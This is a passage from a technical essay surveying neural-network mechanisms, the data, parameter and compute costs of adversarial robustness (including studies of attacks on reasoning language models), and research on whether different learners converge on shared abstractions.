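Critics object that this claim predicts nothing, because any computation breaks down into simple functions if there is no limit on their number. A computer consists of logic gates, each of which is easy to understand, but knowing this helps little in predicting what the computer will do or whether anyone can understand its programs. To make predictions, the claim must set limits, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others or passes on at most 30 bits. Researchers could then look for computations that exceed those limits.

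The opposing view is that training is a practical counterpart to Solomonoff's search for the shortest program. On this view, gradient descent works differently but reaches similar solutions, which are compact procedures with reusable parts. Supporters cite networks trained on modular addition and image classification. In an image classifier that Chris Olah and colleagues examined in 2020, a car detector combined the outputs of detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, and many kinds of object shared the same edge detectors.

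Such clear examples are rare, and most of what researchers find inside large models looks messy. Supporters reply that the tools may be at fault. When Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a chip running video games, they could not work out how it operated, although it was certainly executing programs. Their result is a good reason not to conclude too much from a failed search. But if a failed search never counts against the supporters' position, that position too becomes hard to refute.

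The two positions also overlap substantially. If a program is any composition of simple pieces that each take few inputs, then a layered collection of heuristics is a program. The remaining questions are how many pieces a model needs, how widely it reuses them, and whether their number must grow with the range of inputs. Three kinds of experiment would help answer these questions.

| Experiment | Expected with many special-purpose rules | Expected with a compact general program |
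|---|---|---|
| Extend the range of inputs | More rules are necessary, or errors increase | The same parts continue to work |
| Compare common and rare inputs that need equally many steps | More errors on the rare ones | Similar errors on both |
| Disable one part | Errors in the cases it covers | Errors in every task that needs its operation |

The arithmetic studies give mixed evidence on whether models reuse the same mechanisms across tasks. Disabling one type of heuristic in Llama 3 mainly affected the problems it applied to, and about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation. In Haiku, however, changing the lookup feature for adding 6 and 9 altered the date the model gave for a journal as well as its answer to a sum.

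Both kinds of computation can contribute to the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. A shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin was also active at the same time.

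The program view would be favoured if a large model's circuit for some task could handle longer and rarer inputs without growing or losing accuracy. If the model needed new rules for each extension to stay accurate, that would favour the heuristic view. Traces of a few familiar sums cannot show which view is right.

### Exactness from written steps and tools

The arithmetic traces above come from models released between 2021 and 2024, which had to produce the answer in a single pass. Models can also write out intermediate steps and read them back as input, which lets them add one column at a time, as taught in school. A table of 200 entries, covering every combination of two digits and a possible carry, is then enough to add numbers of any length exactly. Because the model writes down each digit, it doesn't have to keep the whole calculation in its internal activity.

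A model can make mistakes even when it uses an exact procedure. If each column is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-digit sum will be right 98% of the time and a 1,000-digit sum only 37%. The model might also skip the procedure and write steps that merely look right. Haiku's description of carrying the 1 shows that a plausible account can differ from the actual computation. But Haiku gave that description after answering, and steps written before an answer can influence it. Researchers can test whether they do by changing one written digit and checking whether the answer changes to match.

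Shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, help separate the effect of following a procedure from the effect of familiarity. A shift of 1 is the easiest to undo step by step, but a shift of 13 is by far the most common in online text. A group that included Thomas McCoy tested GPT-4 with written reasoning and found signs of both effects. The model did better when decoding took fewer steps, but it also did unusually well at a shift of 13. Writing out steps made its answers more systematic without removing the advantage of common cases. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result may not hold for newer models trained specifically to reason in steps.

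A calculator or a short computer program can do the addition exactly, so the model only has to learn when addition is needed and which numbers to pass on. In the *Polymer* example, it would still have to learn that the volume number counts years from 1959. A conventional navigation program handles detours in a similar way, by searching an explicit map again from the taxi's current position. Someone has to survey the streets and keep the map up to date, so exactness still takes work outside the network.

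## What does robustness cost in data, parameters and computation?

A classifier can label almost every ordinary photograph correctly and still fail on copies that look unchanged to a person. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. Random noise and new surroundings also cause errors, but an adversary searches for the worst change within a stated limit. The usual limit, ε, is the maximum change to any pixel. For small photographs, researchers often set ε to 8 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, or about 3%. A model's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly under every change within that limit. Robustness here means resistance to such changes, unless stated otherwise.

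Every classifier known in 2018 was vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four possible reasons: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Human eyesight is evidence against the first, at least for photographs. Bubeck later raised another possibility, that the networks have too few parameters.

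### Data: from one example to many

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which ordinary learning is very easy. Each input is a list of d numbers from one of two classes. The average input is θ for the first class and −θ for the second. Every input equals its class average plus random noise in each number.

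Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Any single entry of an input then indicates the right class only 58% of the time. A learner can use one labelled input as its estimate of θ. To classify a new input, it multiplies the two inputs entry by entry and adds up the products. If both inputs come from the same class, the total has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,600, so its sign is right more than 99.9% of the time.

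Small changes to an input add up just as weak clues do. The learner's estimate is mostly noise, with entries of average size 4.1 where the true ones have size 1. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, because their noise is unrelated to the noise in the estimate and the products largely cancel. But an adversary can shift every number against the sign of the matching entry, so that all the shifts lower the total. A shift of 0.25 per number, only a twentieth of the ordinary noise, lowers the total by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000 = 10,250, which is slightly more than the total's average value. Averaging several labelled inputs makes the estimate less noisy and the rule more robust.

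| Labelled inputs | Average size of an estimated entry | Shift that makes half the answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.99 |

The noise in the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so the number needed is proportional to the variance of the noise in each example. Schmidt and colleagues let this variance grow in proportion to √d, which is about the most noise at which one example is still enough for ordinary learning. Ordinary learning then needs one example in any dimension, while robust learning at a fixed ε needs a number proportional to √d. Going from 10,000 dimensions to a million multiplies that number by ten.

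They also proved that no other method could do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any algorithm misclassifies nearly half the altered inputs, however much computation it uses. In the proof, the adversary computes the best estimate of θ from the examples, subtracts it from inputs of the first class and adds it to inputs of the second. When examples are few, every entry of this estimate is close to zero, so the change stays within the limit. A learner with only those examples can then no longer distinguish the two classes. The same change works against every learner, so this simple model also reproduces the finding that adversarial examples made for one network often cause errors in others.

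How many more examples robustness requires depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second model, every pixel is either −1 or 1 and matches its class slightly more often than not. A learner restricted to weighted sums of pixels again needs far more examples to be robust. But if it first discards detail by rounding each pixel to −1 or 1, it undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is enough. Schmidt and colleagues found that thresholding the pixels in a similar way with a fixed layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white. It made no clear difference on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

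The predicted shortage of data did appear on CIFAR-10. The researchers used adversarial training, which searches for a harmful change to each training image and trains the network on the altered version. The network learned to classify nearly all the training images correctly even under attack. Much of this robustness did not carry over to new images, on which it scored about 87% without an attack and 47% with one.

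Bubeck and colleagues set an upper limit on the data needed for robustness. If one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a learner can find one that is nearly as robust by checking every candidate against a number of examples proportional to log N. Since naming one of N candidates takes log₂ N bits, the data needed grow with the description length of the robust classifier. For the Gaussian task, the limit is proportional to d, which is more than Schmidt and colleagues needed but still manageable. However, checking every candidate would take far too long.

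The extra examples may not all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into two parts, one for wrong answers on ordinary inputs and one for answers that change when the input changes slightly. A learner can measure the second part without labels. The paper shows, in theory and on MNIST and CIFAR-10, that unlabelled images can supply much of the additional data. This doesn't reduce the amount of data needed, but it lowers the price, since labelling is often the expensive step.

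### Parameters: the law of robustness

Solving n equations usually takes n unknowns, so a network with about n parameters should be able to fit n training points. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the number of dimensions of each input. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit of change in its input. A function is robust when this constant is small, because a small change to the input can't alter the output much.

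The theorem covers any class of functions with p adjustable parameters, under three assumptions:

1. The parameters are not enormous, and a small change in them produces a small change in the function.

2. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

3. The labels contain noise. Even someone who knew the true relationship would have an average squared error of σ².

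If a function's average squared error on the training data is below σ² by some margin ε (here an amount of error, not a limit on pixel changes), then with high probability

Lipschitz constant ≥ about (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

where "about" leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof begins with one fixed function of Lipschitz constant L and labels that are randomly −1 or 1. Because of isoperimetry, the function is almost constant, so it can't be near −1 on many inputs and near 1 on many others. One of the two happens with a probability below roughly exp(−d/L²). To fit n random labels it would have to hit that rare region again and again, which has a probability of roughly exp(−nd/L²). If the class contains N functions, then

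chance that any of them fits ≤ N × exp(−nd/L²)

A fit becomes likely only when log N reaches nd/L². Ignoring logarithmic factors, a class with p parameters of limited precision contains about exp(p) distinguishable functions, so p must be at least about nd/L². A function that fits noise smoothly therefore takes about nd/L² bits to describe.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. With all constants set to 1, the law gives the following limits.

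| Parameters | Smallest possible Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 600,000 | 8.9 |
| 4.7 million | 3.2 |
| 47 million | 1 |

Bubeck and Sellke don't expect the figure of 47 million parameters to apply literally, because images of digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. They put the effective dimension between 15 and 150, which lowers the requirement to between 0.9 and 9 million parameters. In an earlier experiment by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law comes closer to these results than the rule of one parameter per image, but most of the gain came with fewer parameters than the law predicts. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The experiment also measured accuracy on new images and limited the change to each pixel, whereas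 the theorem concerns training error and the total size of the change.

Their extrapolation to ImageNet is even less certain. They estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, based on 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundredth of the pixel count. The networks trained for this task at the time had at most about a billion. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension, which would reduce the requirement to 560 million parameters. Some of those networks already had that many.

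The theorem's lower limit on parameters depends on its noise assumption, because without noise a short smooth rule might fit every label. The law therefore describes how many parameters a model needs to memorise noise smoothly, which differs from how many it needs to learn a robust rule. One function that meets the bound stores all the training points and puts a smooth bump of the right height around each. This takes n(d + 1) numbers, or 47.1 million for MNIST, and gives stable but wrong answers around every mislabelled point. A learner could avoid needing so many parameters by stopping once its error reaches the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke mention experiments in which early stopping helped. Shrinking a large network after training does not avoid the limit, because distillation changes the bound only by a logarithmic factor and, in a pruned network, only the remaining weights count.

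Later work has relaxed the other assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to other input distributions. The limit on the size of the parameters is harder to remove, because Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks that violate the law with enormous weights. In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (2026), Shmalo proves that two-layer networks can't do this if their units are piecewise linear, as ReLU units are. Each such unit puts a crease in the function, and creases in different places can't cancel. A smooth function can therefore have only shallow creases, however large the weights that produce them. The proven bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor and doesn't cover units with smoothly curved responses.

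The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of robustness for classifiers, because multiplying a network's scores by ten makes the function ten times steeper but leaves every decision unchanged. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead use the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the decision changes. They prove that a classifier that fits noisy data needs about nd parameters to keep this distance large. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, all the networks fitted at least 99% of the training labels, and the wider ones had larger average distances, though the increase eventually levelled off. The fully connected networks for CIFAR-10 classified only about half of new images correctly, so these results are weak evidence about networks that people would use.

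They suggest that their law may also help explain why large language models generalise, arguing that such models have enough capacity to fit their training data almost perfectly. That premise is doubtful for a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, an example that Morris and colleagues mention. By Morris and colleagues' capacity estimate, the model could hold less than a thousandth of the information in its training text.

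### Computation: robust rules that are hard to find

Even with enough data and parameters, training may fail to find a robust classifier. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task that shows how this can happen. A simple linear rule separates the two classes and is easy to learn, but small changes to the input defeat it. A second rule withstands much larger changes, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it. They hid two well-separated clusters in a few randomly chosen directions of a high-dimensional space and arranged them so that many of their averages match those of plain noise.

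A learner that relies on averages over the data therefore gets almost no information about where to look. Bubeck and colleagues proved that any such learner needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the dimension, even if it can learn each average with extreme precision. Most known learning methods, including gradient descent, work this way. The problem is hard for these learners in much the same way as parity, but parity can be learned by solving linear equations. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut here, and Bubeck and colleagues think finding one would be a remarkable breakthrough.

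The result proves that robust learning can be exponentially harder than ordinary learning, but the researchers designed the task to be hard, so it doesn't prove that the same is true of photographs. Sometimes the obstacle is a poor choice of network. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. After a million training points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones, yet some points on the spheres still fooled it. Bubeck and colleagues note that a robust classifier for this task is easy to construct if one knows what to measure. A classifier that compared each point's distance from the centre with 1.15 would get every point right, and no change smaller than 0.15 could fool it.

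Nobody knows such a rule for photographs, so researchers rely on adversarial training and scale. With the usual ten search steps per image, each adversarial training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how much additional resources help on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images and fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for language models, with images in place of tokens. They let two of its terms, the loss from limited data and the loss that always remains, depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones. With good images, it was best to increase parameters and data at similar rates, as for Chinchilla. With poor images, it was better to devote more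 of the computation to parameters.

Using these results, they trained a network that reached a robust accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10, three percentage points above the previous record. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was already close to 100%. Training the network took 300 million artificial images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Training a language model with 6.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes only about 40 times as many operations, estimated at six per parameter per token.

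The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. This estimate extrapolates a billionfold beyond the largest experiment, so the exact figure is unreliable, and it assumes that training methods don't improve. Still, the prediction is good evidence that scaling current methods alone would not close the gap.

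Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that people would also score about 90%. In roughly 10% of cases, the alteration had changed what the picture seemed to show, so the original label no longer fitted. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from the test counting reasonable answers as errors.

Scale also helps with less hostile changes to images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models on random perturbations, masked regions, image corruptions and style changes. None of these tests used the detailed knowledge of a network that the strongest attacks exploit. A tenfold increase in training data lowered the rate of successful attacks by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained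 on carefully selected images did better than others trained on much larger collections. Since the 36 models also differ in design and training method, the two averages don't isolate the effect of size or data.

### Paying at the time of the answer

Training happens once, but a model can also use more computation each time it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this improves robustness in o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI language models that reason in writing before they answer. Attacks on such models use misleading text rather than altered pixels. When the models reasoned for longer, a variety of attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero, even without adversarial training for the tasks. There were important exceptions in which more reasoning didn't help.

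Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in smaller, openly available models when the intermediate reasoning was hidden. But when an attacker could access the reasoning steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One possible reason is that more steps create more chances for something the attacker wants to appear. If each step has a 0.1% chance of containing it, the chance that it appears at least once is 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000.

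Longer reasoning also seems to be a poor substitute for robust training. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra computation at answer time helps most when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Models that were already robust gained more from it, and differences in model size didn't explain this. If that holds generally, developers will get the most from answer-time computation after some adversarial training. The longer reasoning would then add computation to every answer, including answers to the many users who are not attacking the model.

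### Must accuracy suffer?

Robust training may also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robustness and accuracy conflict in a simple setting. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives a version with specific numbers, in which each input has one strong feature that matches the label (1 or −1) 90% of the time. Each input also has d weak features, which each average 10/√d times the label, with noise of standard deviation 1.

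Each of the 10,000 weak features averages only 0.1 in the direction of the label, but their combined average almost always gives the right answer. An adversary who can shift every number by up to 0.2 can change the weak features' averages from 0.1 to −0.1, so that they point to the wrong class. The strong feature is still easy to read because it is always 1 or −1 before the shift, which is too small to change its sign.

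| Rule | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the strong feature | 90% | 90% |
| Average the weak features | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

No way of combining the features avoids the conflict. After the shift, an input whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. These make up a tenth of the ordinary data. A rule with 99% ordinary accuracy errs on at most 1% of that data, so it classifies at least nine tenths of these inputs correctly. It then misclassifies at least nine tenths of the shifted inputs that look like them, because those belong to the opposite class. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 9%. More data or parameters can't raise this limit, which applies even to a learner that knows the distribution perfectly.

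This conflict depends on which label counts as correct after an input is altered. Bubeck and colleagues count an error only when the model's output differs from the correct label of the altered input. By that definition, the rule that averages the weak features makes hardly any errors here, because an input with reversed weak features belongs to the other class. The conflict arises because Tsipras and colleagues require the label to stay the same. This requirement is usually sensible for photographs, since a person who looks at an altered picture of a cat still sees a cat, but it isn't sensible for the tenth of the CIFAR-10 images on which people changed their minds.

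In other settings the conflict comes from limited data or an unsuitable class of models. In the Gaussian task with entries of 1 and −1, the rule that uses the true θ as its weights is the most accurate on ordinary inputs and also withstands shifts of nearly 1, so a learner with enough data can be both accurate and robust. In the task with binary pixels, if each pixel matches its class 60% of the time, no weighted sum of pixels can withstand changes above 0.3, but rounding the pixels first protects against any change below 1.

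In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for two simple models that additional training examples can widen the gap between robust and standard training in accuracy on unaltered inputs before they start to narrow it. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more data can even lower a robust model's own accuracy on these inputs. An experiment with a fixed data set therefore can't show whether the accuracy lost through robust training is lost permanently or could be recovered with more examples.

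### Useful features that break easily

Real images seem to contain something like the weak features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks rely on patterns that predict the label well but that people don't notice and small changes can reverse. In their best-known experiment, they trained a network only on adversarial examples, each labelled with the wrong answer it had been altered to produce. For example, a picture of a bird, altered so that a classifier mistook it for a bicycle, was labelled a bicycle. The network still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also appear in real photographs of bicycles.

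They also removed the fragile patterns from the training images. Networks trained on the modified images were less vulnerable but also less accurate on natural images, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts. The toy distribution predicts this loss of accuracy, because a representation that drops fragile features keeps less information about the label. The experiment doesn't show whether a better learner could recover the accuracy by using sturdier features that current networks miss.

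Fragile features can't account for every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that exploit patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one set of weights. Giving up a fragile feature lowers accuracy because the network loses information that helps it predict, but removing a bug involves no such loss and need not lower accuracy.

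Superposition is one possible source of such bugs. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and represents 1,000 features at right angles to each other, plus one more whose direction overlaps equally with all of them. Each overlap is 1/√1,000, or about 3%. If an adversary raises each of the 1,000 features by that fraction of its normal strength, the layer's activity becomes identical to that of the extra feature at full strength. A tiny change in each feature thus makes the network respond to something that isn't there. This geometric argument doesn't show that trained classifiers fail for this reason. To test that, researchers would have to vary the amount of superposition and see whether vulnerability changes with it.

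If fragile features mostly consist of fine detail, a classifier might resist attacks better by comparing several versions of a picture. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a design of this kind in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), the network receives copies of each image at several resolutions with random noise added, makes predictions from several of its layers, and combines them in a way meant to limit the influence of any one. Random noise makes such a design hard to test, because it can cause an attack to miss a change that would work and that a more thorough attack would find. A high score against standard attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

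### Can more resources remove the weakness?

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports opposing predictions about robustness that two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, made in 2018. Yudkowsky expected functions learned by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles", inputs on which they go wrong, and thought that no realistic amount of computation would remove them. Christiano guessed that a network needs to be larger to classify all slightly altered images correctly than to classify most of them, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data.

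The law of robustness supports the first half of Christiano's guess, at least for networks that fit noisy labels. The CIFAR-10 results give less support to the second half, because matching people on tiny photographs was predicted to take far more resources than anyone had. The essay leans towards Christiano's view, mainly because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues. They adversarially trained networks on larger photographs, then searched for changes to the pictures that would fool the networks. Those changes also altered what people saw when they looked at the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect. The robust networks apparently relied on much the same features as people do. Tsipras and colleagues also found that the representations of robust models fit human perception better.

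All this evidence concerns changes to inputs within a limit that the researchers chose in advance. Adversarial training needs such a limit because it generates the changed inputs and reuses the original labels, which must still be correct. A commenter on the essay points out that neither the limit nor the correct labels are available when an adversary can do anything.

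## Do shared costs lead different learners to the same abstractions?

The robust networks in Gaziv's experiment apparently relied on much the same features of photographs as people do, although brains and networks learn in very different ways. Efficiency might explain such agreement. If representing detail takes many resources, and a few summaries save far more resources than the rest, learners with similar data should form similar abstractions.

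However, the same penalty on detail isn't enough to lead learners to the same abstractions. In the two-bit example, a learner that needs only the first bit and a learner that needs only the second face the same penalty for each bit, yet their best representations have nothing in common. Anyone who expects learners to converge must also explain why they would need the same information. Three hypotheses offer different explanations.

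| Hypothesis | Why learners should agree | Which learners should agree |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction | Only a little information about any system matters far away from it | A wide variety of minds |
| Platonic representation | Text, images and other data all come from the same world, and few representations suit many tasks | Large networks trained on many tasks |
| Convergent abstraction | The learners face similar pressures | Only learners with enough pressures in common |

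### What matters far away

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed that the information relevant far away from a system has many fewer dimensions than the system itself, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries of it. These summaries would be the objects and concepts people ordinarily use.

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) illustrates the reasoning with a mouse fleeing from a cat. Noise soon obscures the effects of each hair's movement, so the mouse has no use for that detail. The cat's position and direction have lasting effects, and would matter just as much to an animal with other goals. The hypothesis thus answers the two-bit problem by proposing that different tasks draw on the same information because little else is preserved over a distance.

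The hypothesis also requires natural abstractions to be roughly discrete. A learner could track a gear's speed or its temperature, but it could also track the speed plus twice the temperature, or the speed plus 2.1 times the temperature. If all such mixtures were equally useful, learners could choose from endlessly many slightly different abstractions and never quite agree.

Chan and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether networks converge on the same abstractions. Different image networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But BERT language models from repeated training runs generalised differently on other tasks. In a study of group composition, a family of problems that includes modular addition, networks learned different representations in different orders even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

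### A gas and its temperature

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its data without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when such a variable can carry over from one model of the world to another. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions, which *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an essay on the idea, describes as follows:

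1. Mediation: given the latent, the parts of the system provide no further information about one another.

2. Redundancy: each part is enough by itself to work out the latent.

The essay describes two pictures by different people that share only a pattern of green lines. Someone who has seen the first picture and wants to predict the second needs to remember only the lines. For a numerical version, let each picture consist of two fair bits, one shared by both pictures and one private to each.

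| Latent | Bits the pictures still share, given the latent | Bits of the latent missing from at least one picture |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| The shared bit | 0 | 0 |
| The first picture's private bit | 1 | 1 |
| The shared bit and the first picture's private bit | 0 | 1 |

Only the shared bit scores zero in both columns, so it is the natural latent. It also has the lowest rate of any representation of the first picture that keeps everything relevant to the second, which makes it the best code under the information bottleneck for any β above 1.

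For an isolated gas, the parts are its exact states at two widely separated times. A litre of helium at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² atoms, so specifying its state takes about 1.5 × 10²³ position and velocity values. Collisions soon scramble nearly all of this information, but the total energy stays the same. Given the average energy, the early positions don't help predict the late ones, so mediation holds. One can calculate the average energy from the state at either time, so redundancy also holds. The temperature of a simple gas is proportional to this average energy, so it summarises everything in the early state that helps predict the late one.

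Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about the gas but use different latents. Bob may use any latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure Bob's latent determines hers if, and only if, hers is natural. The "if" half of the proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Redundancy means Alice can calculate her latent from either the early state or the late state alone. Given Bob's latent, those two states are independent, so Alice's latent must be independent of itself. Only a constant can be independent of itself, so each value of Bob's latent allows only one value of Alice's. Bob's latent must therefore contain the energy, though it may also track much more.

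The theorem allows small violations of mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions, which two real learners almost never would.

Some systems also have no natural latent. Suppose two fair coins agree on 90% of tosses, so each toss of one gives 0.53 bits of information about the other. To satisfy redundancy, a latent must be fully determined by either coin alone. Only a constant meets that condition here, and it fails mediation because the coins are still correlated given a constant.

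The larger gap is that the theorem describes what follows if a latent is natural, but doesn't show that most systems have simple natural latents or that training a network will find them. Chan and colleagues criticised the research programme for such gaps in its theory. In *Brief responses to the critiques*, Wentworth mostly accepted that several key claims lacked theoretical support. He had assumed, from experience with physics, that the constraints on a system would leave only a few dimensions of relevant information, and he conceded that this is arguably false in general. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real learners converge.

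### Comparing networks that see with networks that read

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same reality.

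Researchers can't compare the numbers inside two networks one by one, because the third number in one has no particular relation to the third in the other. They instead compare which inputs each network represents as similar. Huh and colleagues took images with captions from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision networks and the captions to language models, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in both. Their measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average fraction of neighbours the two lists share, so a score of 1 means the lists are identical for every item.

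Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision networks. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, those that did well on many tasks were also more alike. But the highest overlap between a language model and a vision network was only 0.16, meaning the two shared 1.6 out of ten neighbours. With about a thousand items, chance alone would give 0.1 out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement with most of the differences unexplained.

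They suggest three pressures towards convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation if there is one, and a bias towards simple fits narrows the choice further. The third pressure is the efficiency argument itself. They also prove convergence in an idealised world for networks that learn which observations tend to occur together. At the optimum, such a network represents observations a and b so that

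similarity of a and b = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] + a constant

If a and b occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, the base-2 logarithm is 3. Suppose each event produces one image and one sentence, and no two events share an image or a sentence. The probabilities are then the same for images as for sentences, and so are the similarities. Colours come close to this ideal. Huh and colleagues derived roughly the same arrangement of colours from words that occur together in text as from pixels that occur together in images.

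Most data don't meet the condition. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits many different photographs, and no photograph can convey a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they found that more detailed captions increased the overlap. They also expect special-purpose systems to use shortcuts that other systems don't share.

Some evidence suggests that different models' representations share more than nearest-neighbour structure. *Representing Beauty* (2025) describes work by Jha and colleagues, who translated between the representation spaces of different models without paired examples. This would be hard if the spaces shared only nearest-neighbour structure.

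### How much similarity arises by chance?

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses all pairs of inputs at once. Each network yields a table of similarities between inputs, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as vectors. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Random networks can score high on this measure. The CKA of two unrelated representations made of independent random numbers averages about d/(n + d), where d is their width and n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.16 for a width of 192 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192. Real representations vary in fewer independent directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still rises with width. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this inflates similarity scores between large models. Depth inflates them too, because researchers usually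 compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks of 24 and 32 layers, that match is the highest of 768 scores, which makes a high result by chance more likely.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers, and did this many times. The score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed becomes the new zero:

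calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and any score below the threshold becomes 0. The study applied this adjustment to 204 pairs of vision and language models to check whether more capable language models still resembled vision models more closely.

| Measure | Correlation with language ability, raw | After calibration |
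|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, which compares overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Overlap hardly changed because its chance level depends on the number of neighbours, not on the width of the network. The models also agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, which they call the "Aristotelian" hypothesis. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since matching the whole arrangement would also match the neighbourhoods. The original researchers responded constructively, according to *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where Brbić works.

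### Coarse agreement, different details

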